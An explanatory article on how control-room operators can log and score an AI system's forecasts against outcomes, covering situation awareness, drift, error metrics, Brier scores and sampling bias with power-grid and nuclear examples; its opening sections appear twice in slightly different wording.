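# Reviewing AI predictions over time as part of operator situation awareness

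## What operators need to know about a learned system

An operator is the person responsible for a running process, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a hospital ward. Many operators now work with learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, such as forecasting models, image classifiers and language models. These systems output predictions, classifications, conclusions or recommendations. Review means checking those outputs against the outcome, which is usually known later, or against independent evidence, and using the result to revise how far to rely on the system. Review is part of situation awareness, which in human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines) means knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what will happen next.

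Operators in a grid control room receive a forecast every hour of load, the total demand for electricity, and use it to decide which power stations should run and how much capacity to hold in reserve. Suppose the forecast for six this evening is 9,400 megawatts. Besides that figure, the operator needs to know how accurate the model has been recently. If it has come in 300 megawatts low every evening since Monday, the sensible plan differs from the plan for a model that has stayed within 50 megawatts of the actual load. The operator also needs to know whether today resembles the days on which the model does well, or whether it is, say, a public holiday and the first hot day of the year.

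### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who in 1988 divided it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state into the near future.

Control-room work fits this scheme well. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator looking at three parallel transmission lines on a training model of a grid. The operator perceives from the display that one line is out of service and the other two are at about 70% of their thermal limit. The operator understands that each of the two is now the other's only backup, and then imagines losing one. The remaining line would have to carry 140%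 of its limit, would trip as well, and could start a cascading blackout. The operator can then check this estimate against real-time contingency analysis, a program that recalculates the grid's power flows with each line, transformer or generator removed in turn. In the example, the program gives an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's 40%.

The three levels of awareness apply to the forecasting model as they did to the transmission lines. Level 1 is knowing the model's latest output, how old it is, and what data went into it. Level 2 is knowing how reliable the model is now, meaning how far off it has been lately and in which direction. Level 3 is knowing where it is likely to fail next. An operator who sees only the 9,400 has only level 1 awareness of the model, even with excellent awareness of the grid.

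Specialists strongly support the idea that operators need to be aware of the software as well as the process. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report mainly about military operations, describes awareness of an AI system's status, the information it holds, and its current and projected performance as critical to overseeing it. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, similarly says that a system should show how well it is performing now and how able it is to handle upcoming situations.

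The committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, across several domains, where situation awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence for situation awareness in general, but the committee relies on its own judgement when it extends the finding from awareness of a battlefield or an airspace to awareness of a model's reliability. That judgement seems safe, though the same report lists methods for improving people's awareness of AI systems as a research gap.

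### The current picture and the mental model

Situation awareness changes by the minute. It draws on the operator's mental model, a lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails, which changes more slowly. For example, situation awareness includes knowing that the forecast has been low since noon, and the mental model includes knowing that the forecast runs low on the first hot day of the year. Operators use the mental model to decide where to look, and they should revise it when what they see surprises them often enough.

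With conventional tools, an operator's mental model can hold almost all of their knowledge about reliability. Anderson and colleagues list the weaknesses of contingency analysis. The program assumes that the grid moves stably from its pre-failure state to its post-failure state. It cannot work out new operating limits as conditions change, and it generally does not follow a cascade from one tripped line to the next. These weaknesses come from how the program is built, so an operator who learns them once can still use that knowledge next year.

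A learned system's reliability can change after operators finish their training, because engineers may retrain the system and the world may move away from the data it started with. Operators therefore need to know how good its forecasts are now, as well as what they were told in training. The National Academies committee makes a related point about the division of labour between people and AI. When roles are fixed, an operator can keep them in a stable mental model, but when they shift during the work, the operator has to keep track of them as part of the current situation.

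People do not keep track of changes in a learned system well without help. Endsley says that users may not notice when a system's capabilities have changed, and she cites work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form wrong mental models of AI systems and keep them even when corrected. An operator who forms an impression of a forecasting model in its first good month could therefore hold it long afterward. Comparing outputs with outcomes at regular intervals makes the operator check that impression against the facts.

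### Review and its four timescales

Review happens at four speeds. The fastest is a check of each output. Before acting on the forecast of 9,400, the operator can compare it with yesterday's demand curve, the weather, or the figure from the fallback, the non-AI method or manual procedure the control room uses when it does not trust the model. After six o'clock, the meters show the actual demand.

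Once a shift, the operator can check whether the errors of the last eight or twelve hours were larger than usual or all in the same direction, and tell the next crew. Once a month, an analyst can review some 720 hourly forecasts, enough to establish the system's track record, meaning its recorded accuracy overall and under particular conditions such as evenings or storms. After an event such as an outage or a near miss, people reconstruct what the system predicted, how the operator responded and what the actual conditions were.

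Grid operators already have regular routines like this for their conventional tools. The standards that followed the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada require an assessment of the grid's reliability every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to reach a solution. Operators also use written checklists when handing over a shift. Adding a learned system's recent record to these routines would extend an existing practice.

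No single speed of review is enough, partly because outcomes also arrive at different speeds. Operators can check a load forecast against the actual load within hours, but other outcomes take longer. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes a plant that uses an AI system to decide which turbine maintenance it can drop. The reduced maintenance makes spurious turbine trips more likely. Each trip can shut down the reactor, which puts needless demands on its safety systems. Someone checking the recommendation on the day might find nothing wrong with it. The error would show up in a different part of the plant, as a higher count of trips, once enough time had passed for the count to be meaningful.

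The kinds of error also differ. Drift is a lasting change in the data, or in their relation to outcomes, that can make a learned system less accurate. In January 2026, the trade magazine Future Power Technology reported a growing gap between older models' load forecasts and actual demand, with rooftop solar panels and new data centres among the factors complicating the forecasts. A learned model fitted to data from before those changes would have the same problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in December 2025 with eight partner bodies from seven countries, treats drift as a risk to infrastructure in general, listing process models that drift over time among the significant risks of bringing AI into plant control.

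An intermittent error appears only occasionally, so average accuracy stays high. Suppose a forecast is normally off by 2%, but a frozen weather feed pushes the error to 15% for two hours in a month. The monthly average error rises only to about 2.04%. An operator is unlikely to notice that change on a chart, even though the forecast may have mattered most during those two hours.

A warning system can raise a false alarm when there is no problem, or miss a real one. How often operators see each error depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs. Suppose a dangerous overload occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and a warning tool catches 95% of overloads but raises a false alarm in 2% of the other hours. Over 10,000 hours, it will catch nine or ten overloads and raise about 200 false alarms, so roughly one warning in 22 is real. A tool that never warned would be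 right in 99.9% of hours, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a tool that warns about rare events.

### Instruments and learned systems

Operators have always had to judge whether to trust their equipment's outputs. Why should comparing those outputs with outcomes matter more for learned systems?

The three nuclear regulators give the clearest answer, using the example of a reactor control room. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and notice when a circuit misbehaves. Their training teaches them to trust the meters and annunciators on the panel. This trust is justified because the instruments are reliable and predictable, and an operator can usually identify a faulty one by a channel check, which compares redundant sensors of the same quantity, or by looking at an alternate instrument. Anderson and colleagues describe similar habits among grid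 operators, who constantly check their displays against simple rules, such as that the power flowing into a node should equal the power flowing out.

No such rule connects the figure of 9,400 megawatts to the thousands of fitted parameters that produced it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that many modern AI systems are black boxes, which give the user little information about how inputs become outputs. The systems can also change in service, so an earlier confirmation of good performance may quickly become obsolete. They may fail in unexpected ways, and the failure may spread unpredictably through the equipment around them. A forecasting model given nonsensical inputs will commonly return an ordinary-looking number, whereas a contingency analysis that cannot solve a case reports that it has no solution, and the operator telephones an engineer.

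An operator who cannot inspect how a system works has little besides its record of results to judge it by. I think this is the main argument for reviewing its predictions over time. An acceptance test before installation is not enough on its own, because the record it provides goes out of date.

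## What operators need to know about a learned system

An operator is the person responsible for a running process, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or a hospital ward. Many operators now work with learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, such as forecasting models, image classifiers and language models. Their outputs may be predictions, classifications, conclusions or recommendations. Later there is usually an outcome, meaning what turned out to be true. Review means checking outputs against outcomes or independent evidence, and using the result to adjust how much to rely on the system. Review is part of situation awareness, the term in human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines) for knowing what is happening in a process, what it means and what will happen next.

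An operator can't judge from a forecast alone how far to rely on it. Suppose a grid control room receives an hourly forecast of load, the total demand for electricity, and the operator uses it to decide which power stations should run and how much capacity to hold in reserve. The forecast for six this evening is 9,400 megawatts. If the model has come in 300 megawatts low every evening since Monday, the operator should plan differently than if it had stayed within 50. It also matters whether today resembles the days on which the model does well, or whether it is a public holiday and the first hot day of the year.

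### Three levels of awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force. In 1988 she divided it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of one's surroundings, level 2 is comprehending what they mean, and level 3 is projecting their state into the near future.

Control-room work fits this scheme well. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) describes an operator monitoring three parallel transmission lines on a synthetic grid model. The operator perceives from the display that one line is out of service and the other two are near 70% of their thermal limit. The operator understands that each of the two is now the other's only backup, then predicts what would happen if one failed: the other would have to carry 140% of its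 limit, would trip as well, and could start a cascading blackout. The operator can check this estimate against real-time contingency analysis, a program that recalculates the grid's power flows with each line, transformer or generator removed in turn. Here the program calculates an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's estimate of 40%.

The same three levels of awareness apply to the forecasting model as to the transmission lines. Level 1 is knowing the model's latest output, when it was produced, and what data went into it. Level 2 is knowing how reliable the model is now, meaning how far off it has been lately and in which direction. Level 3 is knowing where it is likely to fail next. An operator who sees only the forecast of 9,400 has just level 1 awareness of the model, even if their awareness of the grid is excellent.

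Specialists broadly agree that operators need to be aware of the software as well as the process. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report mainly about military operations, describes awareness of an AI system's status, the information it holds, and its current and projected performance as critical to overseeing it. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) similarly argues that a system should show how well it is performing now and how able it is to handle upcoming situations.

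The committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, across several domains, where situation awareness predicted performance. This is good evidence for the value of situation awareness in general, but applying it to awareness of a model's reliability is the committee's own judgement. That judgement seems safe, although the same report lists methods for improving people's awareness of AI systems as a research gap.

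### The current picture and the mental model

Situation awareness changes by the minute. It depends on the operator's mental model, a lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails, which changes more slowly. For example, an operator may be aware that the forecast has been low since noon, and know from their mental model that it runs low on the first hot day of the year. Operators use the mental model to decide where to look, and they should revise it after enough surprises.

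Operators can hold almost all their knowledge of a conventional tool's reliability in their mental model of it. Anderson and colleagues list the weaknesses of contingency analysis. The program assumes that the grid moves stably from its state before a failure to its state after, cannot work out new operating limits as conditions change, and generally does not follow a cascade from one tripped line to the next. These weaknesses come from how the program is built, so an operator who learns them once can still use that knowledge next year.

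A learned system's reliability can change over time, because engineers may retrain it and because the world may move away from the data it started with. The National Academies committee makes a related point about how people and AI divide work. An operator can keep fixed roles in a stable mental model, but has to track roles that shift during the work as part of the current situation. Operators likewise need to know how good the system's forecasts are now, and can't rely only on what they learned in their own training.

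Endsley points out that users may not notice that a system's capabilities have changed. She cites work by Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily adopt wrong mental models of AI systems and then resist correction. An operator who forms an impression of a forecasting model in its first good month could hold it long afterward. Regularly comparing the model's outputs with outcomes gives the operator a reason to revise that impression.

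### Review and its four timescales

Operators review predictions at four speeds, and the fastest is checking each output. Before acting on the prediction of 9,400, the operator can compare it with yesterday's demand curve, the weather, or the figure from the fallback, the non-AI method or manual procedure that the control room uses when it does not trust the model. After six o'clock, meter readings show the actual demand.

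Once a shift, the operator can check whether the errors of the last eight or twelve hours were larger than usual or all in the same direction, and tell the next crew. Once a month, an analyst has about 720 hourly forecasts, enough to establish a track record, meaning the recorded accuracy of past outputs, both overall and under particular conditions such as evenings or storms. After an event such as an outage or a near miss, people reconstruct what the system put out, what the operator did about it and what was actually happening.

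Grid operators already follow regular routines with their conventional tools. The standards that followed the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America require a grid reliability assessment every 30 minutes. Anderson and colleagues report that most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair the model if the software fails to reach a solution. Operators also use written checklists to hand over a shift. Adding a learned system's recent record to these routines would build on existing practice.

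Reviewing predictions at a single speed is not enough, partly because their outcomes also arrive at different speeds. The outcome of a load forecast arrives within hours, but others take longer. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, gives the example of a plant that uses an AI system to decide which turbine maintenance it can reduce. Less maintenance makes spurious turbine trips more likely, and these lead to reactor trips that put undue demand on the reactor's safety systems. Someone checking the recommendation on the day might find nothing wrong with it. The error would appear later as a higher number of trips, once enough time had passed for the count to be meaningful.

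The kinds of error also differ. Drift is a lasting change in the data, or in how the data relate to outcomes, that can make a learned system less accurate. The trade magazine Future Power Technology reported in January 2026 that the gap between older models' load forecasts and actual demand was growing, with rooftop solar panels and the boom in data centres among the complications. A learned model fitted to data from before those changes would have the same problem. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, lists process models that drift over time among the significant risks of bringing AI into the systems that run essential services.

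An intermittent error comes and goes while average accuracy stays high. Suppose a forecast is normally off by 2%, but a frozen weather feed raises the error to 15% for two hours in a month. The monthly average rises from 2% to about 2.04%. That change is too small to notice on a chart, even though those two hours may have been when the forecast's accuracy mattered.

A warning system can raise a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no problem, or it can miss a real problem. How often operators see each error depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs. Suppose a dangerous overload occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and a warning tool catches 95% of overloads but raises a false alarm in 2% of the hours without one. Over 10,000 hours, it will catch nine or ten overloads and raise about 200 false alarms, so roughly one warning in 22 will be real. Overall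 accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool predicts rare events, because a tool that never warned would be right in 99.9% of these hours.

### Instruments and learned systems

Operators have always had to judge whether to believe their equipment. Why should learned systems make review more central than it was?

The three nuclear regulators give the clearest answer, using the reactor control room as their example. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and notice when a circuit malfunctions. Their training teaches them to trust the meters and annunciators on the panel. This trust is justified because the instruments are reliable and predictable, and an operator can usually find a faulty one by looking at an alternate instrument or doing a channel check, which compares redundant measurements of the same quantity. Anderson and colleagues describe similar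 habits among grid operators, who constantly test their displays against simple rules, such as whether the power flowing into a busbar equals the power flowing out.

No such rule connects the 9,400-megawatt figure to the fitted parameters that produced it. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that many modern AI systems are black boxes, which give the user little information about how inputs become outputs. The systems can also change in service, so earlier confirmation that they perform well may quickly become out of date, and they may fail in unexpected ways. When contingency analysis cannot solve a case, the operator sees this and calls an engineer, but a forecasting model that receives corrupted data will often return an ordinary-looking number.

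The main argument for reviewing a learned system's predictions is that an operator who cannot inspect its mechanism has little else to judge it by. An acceptance test before installation is not enough on its own, because it covers only the system as it was at the time.

Conventional automation can also baffle people, so the contrast with learned systems is one of degree. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, an article based on an interview with Endsley, describes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. Investigators attributed both to a system that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down and that the pilots had not properly learned to switch off. That system was ordinary software, so an engineer could have read its logic and added the missing explanation to the manual. But Endsley observes that even the developers of a learned system often do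 not know which features of a situation it relies on.

The regulators worry about two opposite reactions. Operators may second-guess everything an AI system puts out, or they may assume it is always right and become complacent, checking it less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Operators who stop checking no longer serve as a backup. The regulators know control rooms and reason carefully, but they have little operating experience with AI to draw on. Their paper states that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance, and it acknowledges that the nuclear industry has so far made little use of AI in safety applications. It adds that no method yet exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

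### Why better systems are harder to oversee

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the problem does not shrink as industrial automation improves, because machines take over the routine work and people, who must still step in when the machines fail, lose the skill to do it through lack of practice. Endsley extends the argument to AI, starting from what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automation there is, and the more reliable it is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

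She adds five ironies to this. The first, that AI is still not that intelligent, relies on ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 and is now the most dated. The other four require only that systems sometimes go wrong. More adaptive systems are harder to understand. As a system becomes more capable, people get worse at compensating for its shortcomings, and its limits and biases become harder to detect. Finally, more natural language makes it harder for people to tell how far to trust a system, because fluent prose hides a claim's source, its age, and any conflicting data.

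Endsley cites research by Bagheri and Jamieson, which found that people can often compensate for an unreliable system by watching more closely when it is likely to have difficulty. To do this, they need to know when difficulty is likely, and they could learn this from a track record sorted by conditions. Their own impressions are a poor guide. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own ratings of it. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness and 45% reported increased complacency.

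A fair objection to the conundrum is that a better system also makes fewer errors. Suppose a model errs once in 20 outputs and its operators catch nine errors in ten, so five errors per thousand outputs get through. A better model errs once in a thousand outputs, and its less watchful operators catch only three errors in ten, so 0.7 per thousand get through. The better model is still safer unless an uncaught error now does about seven times as much harm, which is possible. Endsley refers to Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation improves routine performance but makes failures in unusual situations more catastrophic. The conundrum is therefore a reason to use some of the gain for review, especially where errors do the most harm, rather than a reason to keep worse software.

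The evidence for this part of the case is uneven. Researchers have measured the loss of awareness among people who monitor automation, and one review that Endsley cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Endsley's claim that learned systems make matters worse than older automation did is an argument, and she words it as one ("it can be argued"). The idea that regularly comparing outputs with outcomes would restore the lost awareness is a further inference. The findings about compensation make it plausible, but it is still expert judgement.

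### Learned systems in grid control rooms

Control rooms are adopting these systems slowly. Anderson and colleagues describe grid operators as sceptical of new technology and say they demand extreme consistency, availability and accuracy from it. Researchers have proposed AI methods for contingency analysis since the 1970s, yet as of August 2024 utilities had deployed few of them, if any. Valid training data is also hard to assemble because the grid's layout keeps changing.

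Forecasting is the more natural place to start using AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning as a way to make forecasts more accurate and to support operators' decisions at critical moments. The trade outlet Verdict reports that Hydro-Québec has had success with an AI model for load forecasting. Between late 2022 and early 2023, CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, to find out where the energy sector was using AI and what was hindering its use. The survey predates most of the language-model tools now available.

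By 2026 those tools had reached the alarm display. In April, EPRI (2026), the American utilities' research institute, presented slides offering a language-model tool for testing. The tool ranks alarms, answers plain-English questions about them and produces summaries for control-room use. In June, Choi (2026) presented a similar alarm dashboard from a US national laboratory in *Control Room of the Future*. Its AI model runs on the operator's own premises. Utility managers remain cautious. According to T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption*, speakers from Dominion Energy, Duquesne Light and Southern Company told a 2026 conference that the success of AI would depend less on the technology than on transparency, repeatable results and human oversight.

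Alarm summaries are harder to review than forecasts. Operators can check a forecast of 9,400 megawatts for six o'clock against the meters at that time, but to find out whether a summary of 300 alarms left out the one that mattered, someone has to go back to the raw alarm log. If nobody does, the omission is never recorded, and operators will think the tool is more reliable than it is.

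## Recording predictions and comparing them with outcomes

Reviewing predictions depends on a log with one entry for every output a learned system issues. The software records each output as it is issued, adds the outcome once it is known, and calculates a score by comparing the two. Weather services have done this for decades and call it forecast verification. Operators in other fields can use most of the method, though outcomes in a power grid or a plant are often harder to establish than rainfall.

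### What goes into the log

Suppose that at 06:00 on a Thursday the model forecasts a load of 9,400 megawatts for 18:00 that day. The log entry records the forecast, the time it was issued, the hour it refers to and any confidence the model attached, such as an 80% chance that load will fall between 9,200 and 9,600 megawatts. It also records the inputs, the model's version number and what the operator did, which in this case was to schedule one more gas turbine. At 18:00 the measured load is 9,700 megawatts. The software adds this outcome to the entry and calculates the error, forecast minus outcome, as −300 megawatts.

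Recording the inputs lets an analyst tell whether a bad forecast came from the model or from a bad weather feed. Recording the version number matters because some models change often. ERCOT retrains its models of battery charge and large flexible loads at the start of every day on the previous 240 hours of data, so a week of forecasts comes from seven differently fitted sets of models. In its example of a predictive-maintenance system, CISA recommends a similar log of timestamps, inputs and outputs. It also advises identifying the AI system in the log separately from ordinary users and machines.

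Later forecasts must not overwrite earlier ones. A model that updates every hour will issue many forecasts for 18:00, perhaps 9,520 megawatts at noon and 9,680 at 17:00. If the database keeps only the latest, the record will show an error of 20 megawatts, but the operator had to decide about the turbine in the morning, when the error was 300. If the log keeps every forecast, an analyst can score them separately by lead time (how far ahead the model made them).

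The entry must also be made before the outcome is known. People who reconstruct a forecast afterwards already know the outcome and may pick the version that came closest to it. Rerunning today's model on last month's data is also an unreliable way to recover the old forecast, because engineers may have changed the model or cleaned the data since.

When an AI system states a prediction in words, operators need to record at the same time how they will test it. "This generator is likely to fail" can never be proven false, because the generator could still fail later. CISA's example sets a goal of detecting failures 30 days in advance, and operators can mark a warning with that time limit right or wrong on a known date.

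### Scoring a forecast

Three formulas cover most numerical forecasts. For n forecasts f and their outcomes y:

Mean error (bias) = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)

Mean absolute error (MAE) = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − yᵢ|

Skill = 1 − (MAE of the model ÷ MAE of a baseline)

The mean error shows whether a model tends to predict too high or too low, but positive and negative errors cancel out. The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the sign and gives the average size of an error. Skill compares the model's accuracy with that of a baseline forecast that takes no intelligence to make, because any forecaster can look accurate when the weather is easy to predict. *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists (JWGFVR), lists the usual baselines as random chance, the long-term average and persistence (assuming that conditions stay as they are). A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better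 than the baseline, and a negative value is worse.

The table gives invented figures in megawatts for twelve hours of that Thursday. The baseline is "same as yesterday".

| Hour | Forecast | Actual load | Error | Yesterday's load | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 7,850 | 7,800 | +50 | 8,050 | +250 |
| 11:00 | 8,060 | 8,000 | +60 | 8,260 | +260 |
| 12:00 | 8,250 | 8,200 | +50 | 8,480 | +280 |
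| 13:00 | 8,410 | 8,350 | +60 | 8,630 | +280 |
| 14:00 | 8,540 | 8,500 | +40 | 8,770 | +270 |
| 15:00 | 8,720 | 8,650 | +70 | 8,900 | +250 |
| 16:00 | 8,950 | 8,900 | +50 | 9,100 | +200 |
| 17:00 | 9,260 | 9,300 | −40 | 9,420 | +120 |
| 18:00 | 9,400 | 9,700 | −300 | 9,620 | −80 |
| 19:00 | 9,290 | 9,500 | −210 | 9,400 | −100 |
| 20:00 | 9,070 | 9,000 | +70 | 8,890 | −110 |
| 21:00 | 8,600 | 8,500 | +100 | 8,400 | −100 |

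The mean error is zero, because small over-forecasts in nine of the hours cancel the shortfall in the other three. The MAE is 92 megawatts, about 1% of the average load. The baseline's MAE is 192 megawatts, so the model's skill is 1 − 92/192, or 0.52. A manager who saw only these numbers would think the model was performing well.

At 18:00 and 19:00, though, the model is 255 megawatts too low on average, while the baseline is only 90 too low. Skill for those two hours is 1 − 255/90, or −1.8, so the operator would have done better using yesterday's load. One bad evening could be chance, but errors of −290, −310 and −280 megawatts at 18:00 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would mean the model has a persistent fault at the hour when the grid has the least spare capacity.

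ERCOT's published figures include a real example of this. In a typical week, its forecast of large flexible loads had an average error of 6.62%, but in the three evening hours the error was 16.01%, or about 449 megawatts. ERCOT gives only the size of these errors, so the evening forecasts may have been too high, too low or both. Its forecast of battery charge, however, was more accurate in the evening hours than over the whole week.

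The remedy is to score each hour, season or type of weather separately. JWGFVR lists whether to pool or divide results as one of the basic issues of verification. Dividing them leaves small samples. A month contains only about 30 forecasts for 18:00 at any one lead time, and far fewer for rare conditions, which may be the ones that matter. According to EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative*, modern load forecasts are accurate on average but can perform poorly in extreme events such as the winter storm of December 2022.

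An hourly score can also mislead about timing. If the model predicts a peak of the right size but an hour early, it gets one error for being too high and another for being too low. In a dissertation on load forecasting, Shukla proposes five error measures for particular applications, so that utilities can judge peak timing directly.

### Scoring probabilities

A model may instead give a probability, such as a 70% chance that the evening peak will exceed 9,500 megawatts. No single evening can prove that figure wrong. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, averages the squared gap between each stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

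Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If an event happens with frequency q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p equals q. A model therefore can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence or hedging.

The Brier score mixes several qualities into one number, so analysts also draw up a calibration table. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. Here are 100 invented morning forecasts of whether the peak would exceed 9,500 megawatts:

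| Stated probability | Forecasts | Peaks above 9,500 MW | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 4 | 8% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.158. The peak exceeded 9,500 on 29 of the 100 days, so a forecaster who stated 29% every morning would have scored 0.206. The model's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.158/0.206, or 0.23. The model is useful, and its lower probabilities are close to the observed frequencies, but the operator should be wary of its 90% forecasts. If 90% were right and the days were independent, the peak would exceed 9,500 on six or fewer of ten such days only about once in 80 tries. The evidence against the 90% figure is weaker if most of those ten days fell in the same heatwave.

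Weather forecasters choose scores according to the type of forecast. *Verification methods*, a list from the US Weather Prediction Center, gives mean absolute error and bias for continuous quantities, detection and false-alarm rates for yes-or-no forecasts, and the Brier score for probabilities.

### Machine-learned forecasts in use

A Norwegian case shows what a utility can learn by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Every day before noon, Nordic utilities must tell the power exchange how much electricity they expect to lose in their lines during each hour of the next day, and they pay for the imbalance if they are wrong. In *Day-ahead forecasting of losses in the distribution network*, Dalal, Mølnå and colleagues describe how the power company TrønderEnergi took over this forecasting for the utility Tensio. Operators had been using a simple formula and adjusting the result by hand when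 it looked wrong. Nobody monitored how accurate the forecasts were.

A machine-learning system replaced the formula in July 2019. It keeps eight models for each of three sub-grids and stores every model's predictions. Each day it discards any model whose input data are missing and, for each sub-grid, picks the remaining model that did best on the same day of the previous week. The operators still submit the forecast as a bid.

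Over the first three months, the new system had an average error of 7.26%, compared with 12.17% for the old formula, a reduction of 40%. Reusing last week's measurements as the prediction gave an error of 9.00%, so the old formula, even with regular manual adjustments, did worse than this simple baseline. The new system improved on the baseline by 19% over the three months and by 29% over about eleven months, including the winter. The developers evaluated their own system, and they note that the old formula had not always been so poor. They estimate that the new system saves $15,000 and 100 hours of work a year.

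Errors also cancelled across sub-grids in their results, as they did across hours in the load table. The best models for the three sub-grids had errors of 9.3%, 12.5% and 13.3%, but the error for the total was 8.7%. An operator responsible for one sub-grid would underestimate its error by looking at the total.

Control-room engineers at Britain's grid operator, NESO, consult a machine-learning forecast of solar generation daily. Open Climate Fix, which developed the tool, describes it as 2.8 times more accurate than earlier ones in its announcement, *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*. That ratio matches the result of a back-test (a trial on past data) in NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026). On data from 2021, the mean absolute error was 233 megawatts, against 650 for the forecast NESO had then. NESO later compared the tool with two forecasts in use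 and found that its errors were 38% and 39% lower, which makes it about 1.6 times as accurate. The comparisons cover different models and lead times, so back-testing may not be the only reason the ratios differ. The frequency of large errors may be the most useful figure for an operator. Errors of a gigawatt occurred on 5% of days with the new tool and 23% with one of the older forecasts.

The outcome of a solar forecast can itself be uncertain. NESO compares its forecasts with estimates of solar output, and the national estimate does not equal the sum of the regional ones. The log therefore needs a record of which measurement counts as the outcome.

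### When outcomes arrive late

Dalal and colleagues received a first figure for the grid's electricity losses the next day, but it then kept changing for five or six days, by as much as 40% from one day to the next. In the old database, revised figures sometimes replaced the originals, leaving no record of them. A good log keeps every version of the outcome with its date, so that an analyst can give the prediction a provisional score early and a final one later.

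Delay can also bias the score. Suppose a maintenance model warns on 1 June that 20 machines will fail within 30 days. By 10 June three have failed, and the log has three resolved warnings, all correct, because a warning can't turn out false until its 30 days are over. If eight machines have failed by then, 40% of the warnings were correct. Analysts should leave a batch of warnings out of the final score until its period has ended.

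An operator who can't wait that long can look for independent evidence. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature or voltage, or against their own senses. If a model predicts that a bearing will fail, a vibration reading may support or weaken the prediction within a day. But vibration is only a symptom of failure, and the reading isn't independent if the model used the same sensor, since a fault in that sensor would affect both the prediction and the check.

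*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers and articles, notes that outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers then watch for changes in the system's inputs and outputs, for instance on control charts, which plot a measure over time against limits. Such changes suggest that accuracy may have fallen, but they don't show by how much.

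### When nobody checks

Some outcomes stay unknown because no one checks them. In 2018, Tensio's data for one sub-grid were wrong by 25 to 40 megawatts an hour for two months, and no one noticed for months. The manual check covered only the total for all three sub-grids. ERCOT reports that some errors behind abnormal market prices could go undetected for over six months under its rule-based checks.

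Checking only the cases a classifier flags can make it look better than it is. For example, a classifier reads thermal images of 1,000 transformers and flags 50 as faulty. Crews open those 50 and find faults in 40, so 80% of the flags were right. Nobody opens the other 950, so the log contains no missed faults and the classifier appears to have found every fault, even if it missed some.

Random checks can correct this. If crews also inspect 100 of the 950, chosen at random, and find two with faults, the best estimate is that the classifier missed 19. That would mean it caught about 40 of 59 faults, or 68%. The choice has to be random because crews who pick the transformers that look suspicious will find more faults than average and overstate the number missed.

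With only 100 inspections, the estimate is imprecise. Finding two faults is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which means between 2 and 67 missed faults. The classifier may therefore have caught anywhere from 37% to 95% of all faults. More inspections would narrow the range, but rarer faults require more inspections.

### When the operator changes the outcome

A correct warning can look false because the operator acted on it. For example, a model predicts that a pump will fail, the crew replaces a worn part, and the pump keeps running. A simple comparison counts this as a false alarm. If engineers later retrain the model on that record, it will learn to treat real signs of wear as harmless.

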